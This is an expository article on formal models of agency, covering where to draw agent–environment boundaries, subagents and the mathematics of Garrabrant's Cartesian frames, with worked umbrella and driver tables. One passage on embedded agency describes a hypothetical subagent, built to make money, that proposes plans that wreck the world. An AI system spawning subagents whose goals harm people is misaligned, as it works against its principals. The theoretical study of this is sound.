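# Agent boundaries and subagents in formal models of agency

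## Why the line between agent and environment is a choice

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that selects among options: a person, a firm, a chess program. Its environment is whatever else affects the outcome. A formal model of agency describes both mathematically, so that one can prove results about what the agent could bring about, what it could learn and which choice would serve it best. The modeller must first decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. The mathematics does not determine where this line goes, so two modellers can draw it in different places and both get a usable model of the same situation. The same freedom allows a modeller to describe subagents, which are agents whose choices, together with other factors, determine what a larger agent does. The theory of Cartesian frames, which goes back to Scott Garrabrant's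 *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), is one framework built to handle both the choice of boundary and subagents.

### Cases with more than one possible line

In the lecture *Form, Substance, and Difference*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1970) asked where a blind man's mental system begins when he walks with a stick: at the handle of the stick, at his skin, halfway up the stick, or at the tip. He thought that, as they stand, these are "nonsense questions". The stick carries information from the street to the man's hand, and Bateson's rule was to draw the boundary without cutting any pathway needed to explain the behaviour. Explaining how the man walks requires the street, the stick and the man, because each tap guides a step and each step leads to a new tap. When he sits down to lunch and one wants to explain his eating, the stick is no longer part of the system.

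Bateson's example supports the view that the right line between agent and environment depends on what one wants to understand. The man and his stick are the same at lunch as on the street, and only the thing to be explained has changed. Bateson's rule still excludes some lines for a given purpose. His aim also differs somewhat from a decision theorist's, since his circuit includes the street, which a decision theorist would put in the environment.

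We can call a choice of what counts as the agent and what counts as its environment a carving. If the agent is a footballer deciding whether to pass, her environment includes her teammates, the opponents, the referee and the pitch. If we take the whole team as the agent instead, her teammates become part of the agent, and the others remain in the environment. Her choice to pass, which was complete in the first carving, is now only part of the team's choice.

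The boundaries we draw around agents can also nest and overlap. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) use the example of a corporation in *Cartesian Frames*. One can treat the whole corporation as an agent, or its sales and finance departments, or individuals such as the chief executive, the janitor and a personal assistant. The assistant might be a subagent of the sales department and of the corporation, but not of the finance department. Game theory starts from a list of separate players, so it has no good way to represent an assistant, her department and her employer all at once.

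Their other case involves one person at two times. Suppose a driver can reach her destination by a seaside road, a highway or a country road, and she promises not to take the country road. The roads and the weather stay the same, but she now has two options instead of three. Garrabrant and his co-authors count the driver after the promise as a subagent of the driver before it. Her remaining choices all lie within the earlier driver's choices, as a player's lie within a team's, even though she is not part of her earlier self in the way that a player is part of a team.

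Engineers also choose where to draw the line in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto (2018) usually place a robot's motors and sensors outside the agent, along with an animal's muscles and skeleton. Their rule is that whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if the agent knows a great deal about it.

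This rule narrows the choice but still leaves several options. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto say that the driver's actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. They lean towards drawing the line differently for different tasks. One robot may even contain several agents, where a high-level agent's decisions are part of the situation that a lower-level agent faces.

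*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) argues that where we draw the line can affect the analysis of a learning method. Suppose, for illustration, that a program shrinks each camera image to a few numbers before it learns anything from them. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment, and the machine does the same thing either way. But reinforcement learning relies on value functions, which give the total reward to expect from each situation. A "situation" is a full image if the shrinking belongs to the agent, and a few numbers if it belongs to the environment. Value functions therefore have no unique definition until we draw the line. A mathematical guarantee about how well a learning method performs can also differ between two equivalent descriptions of the same problem. To address this, Jiang gives a new analysis of one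 algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, that holds wherever we draw the line. Since only some conclusions hold regardless of the line, we have to check which ones do.

### Worlds, options and partitions

A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at the level of detail the model uses. The modeller chooses that level of detail, as well as the line between agent and environment. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a model might contain one world in which Amy has a sandwich for lunch and another in which she has spaghetti. A finer model could split the sandwich world in two, according to whether her socks are red or yellow.

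An option is one way the agent can choose to be. An environment, in the mathematical sense, is one complete way that everything outside the agent could be, which can include what other agents do. For the driver, the options are roads and the environments are kinds of weather. Each combination of road and weather gives a possible world. On the seaside road, she arrives on time with a good view in sunshine, on time without the view under cloud, and late without the view in rain. The highway is fast in any weather.

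If she can see the weather before she leaves, she can also adopt a policy, a rule that sets what she does for each thing she might observe, such as "seaside if it is sunny, highway otherwise." Garrabrant avoids calling an option an "action" because an option may be a single act or a whole policy.

A partition divides a set into parts that do not overlap and together cover it. For example, we can partition the driver's possible worlds into those where she arrives on time and those where she is late, or the atoms of a room into those inside a person and those outside.

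Two standard models use most of these terms. At each step of the first, the percept-action loop, the environment sends the agent a percept (something the agent can perceive) and the agent sends back an action. The modeller decides what counts as a percept or an action before the loop starts.

A game table lists one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns, and each cell gives what the two players receive if they use those strategies. The table doesn't represent time, so a plan for a long game, with a reply to every move, takes up a single row.

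### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Both models start with the line between agent and environment already drawn. In *Embedded Agents* (2018), Demski and Garrabrant first used two characters to argue about whether real agents fit such a model. They developed the argument at length in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

Suppose Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him it is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and nothing in it can alter him. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic, and they give as an example AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner.

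Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is inside the world she is trying to affect. This means she has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world and so cannot store a full model of it, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

A boundary fixed in advance causes several problems for Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency." One involves copies. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, so whatever one decides, the other decides too. Demski and Garrabrant argue that whether the first robot should reason as though it controlled both depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself," which could include one body or two. The physical edge of the robot's casing doesn't settle the question, because people who disagree about the answer still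 agree about where the casing is.

Another difficulty is that agents can change over time. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible, but Emmy may rewrite parts of herself or start new processes with their own goals. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a subagent whose only aim is to make money, and the subagent then proposes plans that would make money but wreck the world. A model that treats the whole system as a single chooser cannot represent this conflict.

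It would be tempting to conclude that one should give up the line and describe the world as a single large physical system. But then it becomes hard to say what a choice is. A common way to evaluate an action *A* is to ask how probable each outcome *B* would be given that action:

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* and *A*) / P(*A*)

If Emmy is part of the world that she models, she may come to know what she is going to do. She then assigns probability zero to any action she knows she will not take. Conditioning on such an action gives 0/0, which is undefined, so she cannot compare the action she takes with the ones she rejects. Alexei avoids this problem because his button presses are inputs to the game rather than facts within it.

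So a model of choice seems to need some separation between the chooser and everything else, but the world does not come with that separation marked. Demski and Garrabrant do not reject dualistic models as useless. They treat AIXI as the kind of agent they feel they understand, and they want to understand Emmy comparably well. The argument counts against treating any one boundary as a basic fact about the world, but it does not show that drawing boundaries is a mistake.

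### The start of Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's sequence of twelve posts, which began on 22 October 2020, opens with two complaints about the usual models. One is that they treat the agent and the environment as primitives, which nothing else in the model explains, and assume that the two exchange inputs and outputs in a simple, stable way. The Emmy example illustrates the same point less technically.

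The other complaint is that the usual models describe the world with one fixed set of variables and offer no way to switch to a different set or level of detail. Garrabrant gives the example of a person speaking, whose output could be described as the way she moves her mouth or as the words she says. With a fixed set of variables, the modeler has to choose one. He proposes asking instead which facts about the world she can force to be true or false, including facts about both her mouth and her words.

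His replacement starts from a set of possible worlds and adds a frame, which consists of a set of options, a set of environments and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and an environment. The same set of worlds can have many frames, each dividing agent from environment differently. The aim is to derive inputs, outputs and time from which pairs lead to which worlds, rather than assume them at the start.

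Cartesian frames can fairly be called dualistic, since every frame has an agent on one side and an environment on the other. Garrabrant acknowledges this, and the name "Cartesian" alludes to Descartes's separation of the soul from the physical world. But a frame is only a description of a world that has no such division in it, and a modeller can switch to another frame when one works badly. This is a reasonable reply, though it doesn't explain how to choose a frame. Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence for the Alignment Newsletter, warned readers not to expect a method for finding the agents in a neural network.

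The 2021 paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild presents part of the theory to philosophers. According to the paper, decision theorists have mostly studied how to evaluate the acts open to an agent and have taken the set of acts for granted. Frames are a tool for studying how that set changes with the level of description and how the acts of several agents combine. The basic theory does not address what an agent wants or ought to do.

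*Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) later clarified what the line divides by distinguishing between dividing up objects and dividing up states. For example, a world of three switches, each on or off, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. If we draw a boundary around the first switch and call it the agent, the agent has 2 states and the environment, made up of the other two switches, has 4, giving 2 × 4 = 8 states in total. But we could also let the agent determine whether the first two switches match, and let the environment determine the positions of the first and third. This also gives 2 × 4 = 8 combinations, each of which fixes the positions of all three switches, but the agent is not a group of switches.

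Every boundary around objects yields a division of states, but not every division of states yields a boundary around objects. Garrabrant prefers to work with states because some of the things he wants to model, such as genes, ideas and algorithms, have no particular piece of matter to draw a boundary around. He also ties the division to decision theory, because splitting the world into agent and environment supplies the counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened had the agent chosen differently. Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries had prompted the post, accepted the distinction but objected to the terms, since he wanted "boundary" to cover social boundaries that do not follow the edges of physical objects. Garrabrant agreed that his terms were poor. He had also come to doubt that all the useful divisions of the world share a single underlying one.

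### Three questions to keep apart

A modeller who accepts that the line is a choice still has to decide where to draw it, what lies inside it, and in what order things happen. These three decisions are easy to confuse.

The examples of the stick and the two identical robots are about where to draw the line between agent and environment. Some researchers also claim that whether a system is an agent at all depends on the frame of reference. This is a stronger claim, and being free to move the line is not enough to establish it.

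How to divide an agent into parts is a separate choice from where to draw the line between the agent and its environment. Two analysts can agree that the corporation is the agent and its market the environment, but disagree about whether to divide the corporation into departments or individual employees.

Settling the line between agent and environment, and the parts, still leaves the order of events open. The driver's promise matters only because it comes before her choice of road, and she can follow a policy such as "seaside if it is sunny" only if she sees the sky before she sets off. Neither a game table nor a bare frame represents this order. As Garrabrant points out, if the options in a frame are plans for a whole calendar year, the agent can condition its choice of plan only on facts it can use at the start of the year. Representing what it learns in June requires further structure.

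## Writing a situation down as a frame

To write a situation down as a Cartesian frame, the modeller first chooses a set *W* of possible worlds, which determines how much detail the model keeps. She then lists the agent's options, *A*, and the environments, *E*. Finally, she makes a table with options as rows and environments as columns, and writes in each cell the world that results from that option and environment.

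The formal definition in Garrabrant and colleagues adds nothing to this except notation. A Cartesian frame over *W* is a triple

*C* = (*A*, *E*, ·)

where *A* and *E* are sets and · is a function from *A* × *E* to *W*. The set *A* × *E* contains every pair of an option and an environment, and *a* · *e* is the world that results from option *a* in environment *e*. Because · is a function, no cell can hold two worlds. If the seaside road in rain sometimes makes a driver late and sometimes does not, then "rain" is not yet a complete environment, and the modeller has to split it, perhaps into rain with heavy traffic and rain with light traffic. The same world may appear in several cells, though, and *W* may contain worlds that appear in none.

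Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, which generalise matrices and several kinds of algebraic structure. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant gave them a new name because he interprets them as descriptions of agency, and this interpretation draws attention to different mathematical questions. The table also resembles that of a two-player game, with worlds in the cells instead of payoffs.

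### The umbrella tables

Garrabrant's standard example is an agent who either carries an umbrella or does not, on a day that is either rainy or sunny. There are four possible worlds: *ur* (umbrella, rain), *us* (umbrella, sun), *nr* (no umbrella, rain) and *ns* (no umbrella, sun). If she has to decide without knowing the weather, the frame is:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
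| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

Now suppose she sees the weather before she decides. The worlds and the environments stay the same, but she has two more options:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| umbrella only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* |
| umbrella only if it is sunny | *nr* | *us* |

She has two choices for rain and two for sun, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 rows. Nothing in the second table stands for the act of looking at the sky. The two extra rows are the only difference between an agent who sees the weather and one who does not. What she controls and observes also follows from the table alone.

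In the slides for a talk on the theory, Garrabrant builds the larger table from two small frames. In one it is raining and the agent chooses between *ur* and *nr*, and in the other it is sunny and she chooses between *us* and *ns*. He combines them with the product operation, written &. An option in the product is a pair of choices, one for each small frame, and the environment determines which frame applies. The pair "umbrella in the first, none in the second" is the row "umbrella only if it rains" in the larger table.

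These tables also show why it would be misleading to call the rows actions. The agent can only take the umbrella or leave it, yet the second table has four rows. The table gives no reason to treat the first two rows as the real actions and the other two as policies built out of them. Garrabrant points out that we could equally start with "match the rain" and "match the sun" as the basic options. Always carrying an umbrella would then be the complicated policy: match the rain if it is raining, and match the sun if it is sunny.

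### Swapping the two sides

Every frame has a dual, which we get by exchanging the agent and the environment. The dual of (*A*, *E*, ·) is (*E*, *A*, ⋆), where *e* ⋆ *a* = *a* · *e*. This swaps the table's rows and columns, so taking the dual twice gives back the original frame.

A frame assumes little about what an agent is. In an example from Rohin Shah's summary, the agent is the atmosphere, which can trap sunlight or not, and the environment is whether the ice sheets melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if exactly one does, and cool if neither does. Shah chose the example because it is unnatural, and he says that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, but the resulting table is still a valid frame. Its dual, in which the ice sheets are the agent, has the same entries in the same places, so only the labels distinguish the two. Being able to write a frame for a system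 is therefore no evidence that the system is an agent.

The rows and columns are mathematically symmetric, but they can mean different things. The rows are what the agent could choose. Garrabrant suggests reading the columns as what she is uncertain about, namely what the world is like as a function of her behaviour. On this reading, an environment could be a way of responding to her as well as a plain state of affairs such as rain. For example, the column "it rains exactly when she leaves the umbrella at home" would have *us* in the umbrella row and *nr* in the other. The definition of a frame permits this column, but most modellers would leave it out because of what they believe about weather.

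### Comparing two frames

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce comparisons between frames with their driver, who at first knows only the seaside road and the highway. Then she discovers the country road, which is as fast as the highway in any weather and has a nice view. The entries are numbers for how much she likes each outcome, and these numbers serve as the possible worlds:

| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
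|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her old frame is the same table without the last row. Intuitively, the driver with three roads can do whatever the driver with two roads could do. A morphism makes this precise. A morphism from a frame *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) to a frame *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, such that

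*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

for every option *a* in *A* and every environment *f* in *F*. This equation is the adjointness condition. It requires two ways of working out the result to agree. On the left, we translate the new environment back into the old frame and look up the cell there. On the right, we translate the old option forward into the new frame and look up the cell there.

For the driver, *g* sends each old road to the same road in the larger table, and *h* sends each kind of weather to the same weather in the smaller one. For the seaside road and rain, the left side is the old table's entry, 1, and the right side is the new table's entry, also 1. The two sides also agree for the other five pairs, so this is a morphism from the old frame to the new. No morphism goes in the other direction, because the country road always gives 6. No entry in the old table is 6, so we can't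 send the country road to any old road.

A morphism maps options forward and environments backward because it puts the agent of one frame into the situation of another. Garrabrant compares it to an interface that lets the agent of *C* deal with the environment of *D*. Roughly, he says, a morphism from *C* to *D* means that the agent of *D* is at least as strong as the agent of *C*. Morphisms can be chained, so if a fourth road opens, the map from two roads to three and the map from three to four combine into a map from two to four.

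An agent can be "at least as strong" as another because she has more options, as here, or because she faces fewer possible environments. If the driver learned that it would not rain, we would delete the rainy column, and there would also be a morphism from her old frame to the smaller one.

The two kinds of strength can even conflict. Compare the two-road driver with an agent who has one option, one environment and the outcome 5. There is a morphism from the driver to this agent, because on a cloudy day both roads give 5. There is also one from this agent to the driver, because the highway gives 5 in any weather. So each is "at least as strong" as the other, although only the driver has a choice. In effect, the first morphism fixes the weather as cloudy, and the second commits the driver to the highway. The first also depends on giving a cloudy drive by the sea the same number as a drive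 on the highway. It would not exist if the worlds recorded which road she took.

### Removing duplicates

Two different tables can describe the same situation. If two options lead to the same world in every environment, they are one option as far as the agent is concerned. Formally, options *a*₀ and *a*₁ are duplicates if *a*₀ · *e* = *a*₁ · *e* for every *e* in *E*, and environments *e*₀ and *e*₁ are duplicates if *a* · *e*₀ = *a* · *e*₁ for every *a* in *A*. Merging all duplicate rows and columns gives the biextensional collapse of the frame. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same up to renaming rows and columns. Garrabrant and colleagues mostly treat equivalent frames as interchangeable.

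Duplicates often appear when we describe the worlds in less detail. In the 2021 paper, an agent either asks for chocolate or does not, and the environment settles which snacks are available:

| | oranges only | apples only | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| does not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

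This table has no duplicates. But suppose we care only about how much the agent enjoys the snack, and that she gives either fruit a 2 and chocolate a 3. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row becomes 2, 2, 2, 2. The first two columns are now identical, and so are the last two. Merging them leaves two columns, one for days with chocolate and one for days without:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
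|---|---|---|
| asks for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| does not ask | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit has dropped out, and the modeller did not have to decide in advance that it was irrelevant to enjoyment.

One reader of Garrabrant's sequence reported work in progress on formalising its results in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The definition of a frame allows infinitely many options, so the collection of all frames of every size is too large for HOL to treat as a set. Restricting the theory to finite tables avoids this problem and loses little, since Garrabrant mostly had finite cases in mind. A formal proof can show that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that a particular table fits the situation someone meant to describe.

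### How a table goes wrong

Suppose our driver wants to arrive on time and is planning a trip in a month when it never rains, but the modeller leaves the rainy column in the table. Every road will get her there on time, but according to the table the seaside road does not guarantee this, because she is late if it rains. Claims about what an agent can guarantee cover every column, so including a single environment that cannot occur can make it look as if she cannot guarantee something that she can.

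The remedy is an operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call assuming. Given a subset *F* of the environments, it keeps all the options and deletes every column outside *F*. Deleting too much causes the opposite error. One version of the umbrella table has a third column, with the same entry in every row, for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Without that column, she can guarantee that she carries an umbrella, but with it she can guarantee only that she carries one unless the meteor strikes. Before using the theory, the modeller has to judge whether the meteor could strike, and so whether to include its column.

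Options that differ only in name are less harmful. A table with separate rows for "take the umbrella" and "do not leave the umbrella behind" still correctly shows what the agent can guarantee, and merging the duplicate rows fixes it. The duplication matters only if someone counts rows to measure how much choice she has. A worse mistake is to give the four-row table to an agent who cannot see the weather. Two of the rows are then options she does not have, and checking for duplicates will not reveal this because all four rows differ.

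Worlds that are too coarse are harder to notice. Suppose the modeller of the driver's three roads records only whether she arrives on time. The highway and the country road become duplicates, and so do cloudy and sunny weather:

| | rainy | cloudy or sunny |
|---|---|---|
| seaside road | late | on time |
| highway or country road | on time | on time |

The table now merges the new road with the highway, although she prefers the new road in every weather. This loses nothing if only punctuality matters, but it is a problem if the modeller wants to know which road she should take. Garrabrant and colleagues relate this to a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage, which is what guarantees that the best act in a small, manageable description of a decision would still be the best in a more detailed one. Frames do not guarantee this, but they let us write down both descriptions and the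 map between them.

Starting with too much detail is usually safer than starting with too little. Each detailed world belongs to exactly one coarse world, so we can always simplify. But adding detail back requires new information, because we can't work out which road she took just from knowing that she was on time.

### The objection from free choice

All these tables rest on the assumption that the agent could choose any row. Garrabrant and colleagues openly treat free choice from a set of acts as their most basic assumption, and they link it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

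An embedded agent seems to lack this power. If the past and the laws of physics settle what she does, then one row describes what happens and the other rows describe things that could not have happened. Demski and Garrabrant had themselves written that one obstacle to a theory of embedded agents is that such an agent's environment is not a function. But a frame contains such a function, from options and environments to worlds. Shah accepts part of the objection. He writes that the theory does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws, and that it describes what agency looks like from the inside, once we have decided to treat some part of the world as able to choose.

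Garrabrant replies that a frame is only a description of the world. He asks us to picture the real world as one enormous static object. When we look closely at part of it, we sometimes find that we can work out one thing from another whatever the rest is like, so a function describes that part well. The functions we find depend on which things we group together and which we distinguish. On this view, the umbrella table requires only that what happens at the level of umbrellas and weather depends in a regular way on what the agent does, even if physics has already settled the matter.

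This answers the charge of contradicting physics, but it does not settle how to fill in the rows that the agent never takes. "Embedded Agency" describes two robots that run the same program. Suppose each can turn left or right. If we treat the second robot's turn as the environment, the frame has four cells, and in two of them the identical robots turn different ways, which cannot happen. Deleting a column does not help, because each column contains one possible and one impossible cell. We can instead use a single column, "the other robot does whatever this one does", with "both left" and "both right" as its entries. Both tables satisfy the definition of a frame. To choose between them, we need a view about what depends on the robot's choice, and the assumption that it chooses freely does not provide one. Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice in advance, raises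 the same question.

### What a frame leaves out

A frame doesn't specify probabilities or what the agent will do. It specifies preferences only if the modeller uses numbers for worlds, as in the driver's table, and adds that higher numbers are better. Garrabrant and colleagues leave these additions for later. They expect that a probability measure over environments would let them state within the theory that an agent maximises expected utility, and they think utility would be easier to add than probability.

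The driver example shows how much depends on these additions. If higher numbers are better, the country road beats the highway whatever the probabilities, because it scores 6 in every weather and the highway scores 5. Comparing the country road with the seaside road requires probabilities. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, the seaside road averages (1 + 5 + 7) / 3, or about 4.3, so the country road is better. With a 90 per cent chance of sun and a 10 per cent chance of cloud, the seaside road averages 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8 and is better, although the frame is the same. Even with the probabilities, we would need a further assumption to predict that she takes the better road.

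## Working out what the agent controls and observes

A frame contains no probabilities, but we can work out what the agent could bring about and what she could respond to by inspecting the rows and columns of its table. What she could bring about corresponds to outputs, and what she could respond to corresponds to inputs. Both are sets of possible worlds, and each set represents a fact. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of the set of worlds in which woolly mammoths exist. An agent who controls that set controls whether there are mammoths. For the agent with the umbrella, {*ur*, *us*} represents the fact that she carries one, and {*ur*, *nr*} represents the fact that it rains.

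### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

A set *S* of worlds is ensurable if some option guarantees it whatever the environment does:

Ensure(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : there is an *a* in *A* such that, for every *e* in *E*, *a* · *e* is in *S*}

To check this by hand, look for a row whose entries all lie in *S*. A set is preventable if some row has no entry in *S*:

Prevent(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : there is an *a* in *A* such that, for every *e* in *E*, *a* · *e* is not in *S*}

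A set is controllable if it is both:

Ctrl(*C*) = Ensure(*C*) ∩ Prevent(*C*)

So control takes two rows, one wholly inside *S* and one wholly outside it.

In the two-row umbrella table, the agent cannot see the weather. The umbrella row contains *ur* and *us*, so she can ensure {*ur*, *us*}. She can also ensure every set that contains it, because guaranteeing that she carries an umbrella also guarantees that she carries one or it rains. Most models of agents separate an immediate output, such as a hand movement, from its consequences, but here an agent who can ensure a fact can also ensure everything that logically follows from it.

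Control does not spread in this way. "She carries an umbrella or it rains" is the set {*ur*, *us*, *nr*}. She can ensure it by taking the umbrella, but she cannot prevent it, because it may rain if she leaves the umbrella at home.

The definitions imply that an agent controls something exactly when two of her rows have no world in common, provided the table has at least one column. The driver who knows only the seaside road and the highway has the rows 1, 5, 7 and 5, 5, 5. Both rows contain the world 5, so she controls nothing, even though she can choose between the roads. Once she discovers the country road, which gives 6 in every weather, she controls whether the outcome is 6.

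This also explains the odd result that the two-road driver and an agent with a single option worth 5 each count as "at least as strong" as the other. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that if there is a morphism from *C* to *D*, the agent of *D* can ensure everything that the agent of *C* can. Here there are morphisms both ways, so the two agents can ensure the same sets, which are exactly those that contain 5. "At least as strong" compares what agents can guarantee, and a driver can have more options without being able to guarantee more.

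An agent who can choose between two situations may control something that she controls in neither one alone. Suppose that in one room she has an option that certainly leaves the light on but none that certainly leaves it off, and in another room the reverse. She controls the light in neither room, but she does control it if she can choose which room to enter. Garrabrant had claimed that such an agent controls only what she could control in one situation or the other, and he deleted the claim when a reader, Ramana Kumar, posted a counterexample with the same structure as the room example. The corresponding claim for ensurable sets holds, apart from degenerate cases.

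If the agent can ensure *S*, the environment cannot prevent it. Ensuring *S* requires a row wholly inside *S*, and preventing it requires a column wholly outside *S*. The row and column would share a cell, and the world in that cell cannot be both in *S* and outside it. There may also be facts that the agent cannot ensure and the environment cannot prevent. In the two-row table, the agent cannot ensure that her umbrella matches the weather, {*ur*, *ns*}, and neither kind of weather rules it out. Game theorists record what players can force in the same way, using effectivity functions.

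### Observing as conditioning a choice

Observation in this theory is the ability to make one's choice depend on a fact. Suppose the agent wants to do *a*₀ if *S* holds and *a*₁ otherwise. An option *a* carries out this plan if each of its entries that lies in *S* is the same as the entry for *a*₀ in that column, and each of its other entries is the same as the entry for *a*₁:

if(*S*, *a*₀, *a*₁) = {*a* in *A* : for every *e* in *E*, if *a* · *e* is in *S* then *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*, and if *a* · *e* is not in *S* then *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*}

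The set *S* is observable if the agent has such an option for every pair she might start from:

Obs(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : for all *a*₀ and *a*₁ in *A*, if(*S*, *a*₀, *a*₁) is not empty}

When each column lies wholly inside or wholly outside *S*, we can check whether *S* is observable by splicing rows. A splice joins one row's entries in the *S* columns to another row's entries in the other columns, and *S* is observable if every splice is already a row of the table. In the four-row umbrella table, splicing "umbrella" under rain with "no umbrella" under sun gives *ur*, *ns*, which is the row "umbrella only if it rains". The other splices are also in the table, so rain is observable. The two-row table has no row *ur*, *ns*, so rain is not observable there.

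The slides for Garrabrant's talk give these results for the two tables:

| | two rows (cannot see the weather) | four rows (sees the weather) |
|---|---|---|
| ensurable | {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*}, every set of three worlds, *W* | {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*}, {*ur*, *ns*}, {*nr*, *us*}, every set of three worlds, *W* |
| controllable | {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*} | {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*}, {*ur*, *ns*}, {*nr*, *us*} |
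| observable | {}, *W* | {}, {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*}, *W* |

The preventable sets are the complements of the ensurable ones. Every agent observes the empty set and *W*, because a plan that chooses between two options based on something impossible or certain always picks the same option. Seeing the weather also lets the agent control whether she has her umbrella exactly when it rains, which she could not do before.

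Garrabrant later gave an equivalent definition that makes the splicing easier to understand. An agent can observe *S* exactly when, up to duplicate rows and columns, her frame is the product of two smaller frames, one containing only worlds in *S* and the other only worlds outside *S*. In effect, we can split her into two agents who choose independently, one promised that *S* holds and the other that it does not.

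For a finite table without duplicate rows, we can therefore do the check by counting. The four-row table has two possible entries under rain and two under sun, so it needs 2 × 2 = 4 rows, which it has. The two-row table also needs four rows but has only two.

The count also shows how strict the definition is. Suppose the agent can always carry an umbrella, never carry one, or carry one only if it rains, but cannot carry one only if it is sunny. Her third option depends on the weather, yet rain is not observable, because she has three rows and would need four. To observe a fact, she must be able to follow any one of her options if the fact holds and any other if it doesn't. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions a looser notion, on which an agent can tell two separate sets of worlds apart without having to classify worlds that are in neither set, but the sequence uses the simpler one.

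If an agent can observe two facts, she can also observe whether either holds, whether both hold and whether each fails to hold. This also differs from the usual models, which distinguish what the agent senses from what she infers. When there are finitely many worlds, the sets she can observe are exactly the unions of the parts of some partition. For the four-row table, the partition has two parts, the rainy worlds and the sunny ones.

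### Adding the meteor

Now add the meteor column, with its one new world, *m*:

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* | *m* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* | *m* |
| umbrella only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* | *m* |
| umbrella only if it is sunny | *nr* | *us* | *m* |

Every row now contains *m*, so no two rows are disjoint and the agent controls nothing. Her ensurable sets are the nine from the four-row table, each with *m* added. One of them is {*ur*, *us*, *m*}, which means "if there is no meteor, she carries an umbrella". She can ensure this by choosing the umbrella row, but she cannot prevent it, since a meteor would make it true whatever she chose. She can prevent {*ur*, *us*}, "she carries an umbrella", by leaving the umbrella at home, but she cannot ensure it.

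Here, "controls nothing" means only that there is no fact she can make true or make false, as she chooses, in every environment the table allows. A meteor with a one-in-a-billion chance of striking therefore removes control as completely as a likely one.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* offers two solutions. The first counts ensurable sets as the agent's outputs, so that an agent who might never have existed still has some outputs. The second, which Garrabrant prefers because controllable sets have other useful properties, restricts the columns. Assuming there is no meteor deletes the last column, so the agent again controls whether she carries an umbrella.

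Deleting columns never removes anything she can ensure, prevent, control or observe, because each definition requires a condition to hold in every column, and that is easier to meet with fewer columns. Adding rows never reduces what she can ensure, prevent or control, but it can reduce what she can observe, because each new row creates new pairs that she must be able to splice.

The observable sets in the meteor table are the eight unions of the parts {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*} and {*m*}. Oddly, this means the agent counts as observing the meteor, which strikes before she is born. The meteor passes the splicing check because all four rows agree in the meteor column. Any plan of the form "if there is a meteor do this, otherwise do that" therefore has the same outcome as simply doing "that", which is already one of her options.

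### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

No set is both controllable and observable in any of these tables. The same is true of every frame with at least one environment. The proof uses the lemma that if *S* is observable, then each column of the table lies entirely in *S* or entirely outside it.

To prove the lemma, suppose that *S* is observable but some column *e* is mixed. Then some option *a*₀ gives a world outside *S* in that column, and some option *a*₁ gives a world inside *S*. Because *S* is observable, the agent has an option *a* that carries out "if *S*, do *a*₀; otherwise do *a*₁". If the world *a* · *e* is in *S*, it equals *a*₀ · *e*, which is outside *S*. If it is outside *S*, it equals *a*₁ · *e*, which is inside *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

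In the two-row umbrella table, the contradictory plan would be "if I carry an umbrella, leave it at home; if I leave it at home, carry it". No extra ability would let the agent follow this plan. Rain is also unobservable in this table, but only because the agent lacks a row for the plan, which is itself coherent. Since rain passes the column test without being observable, the lemma gives a necessary but not sufficient condition.

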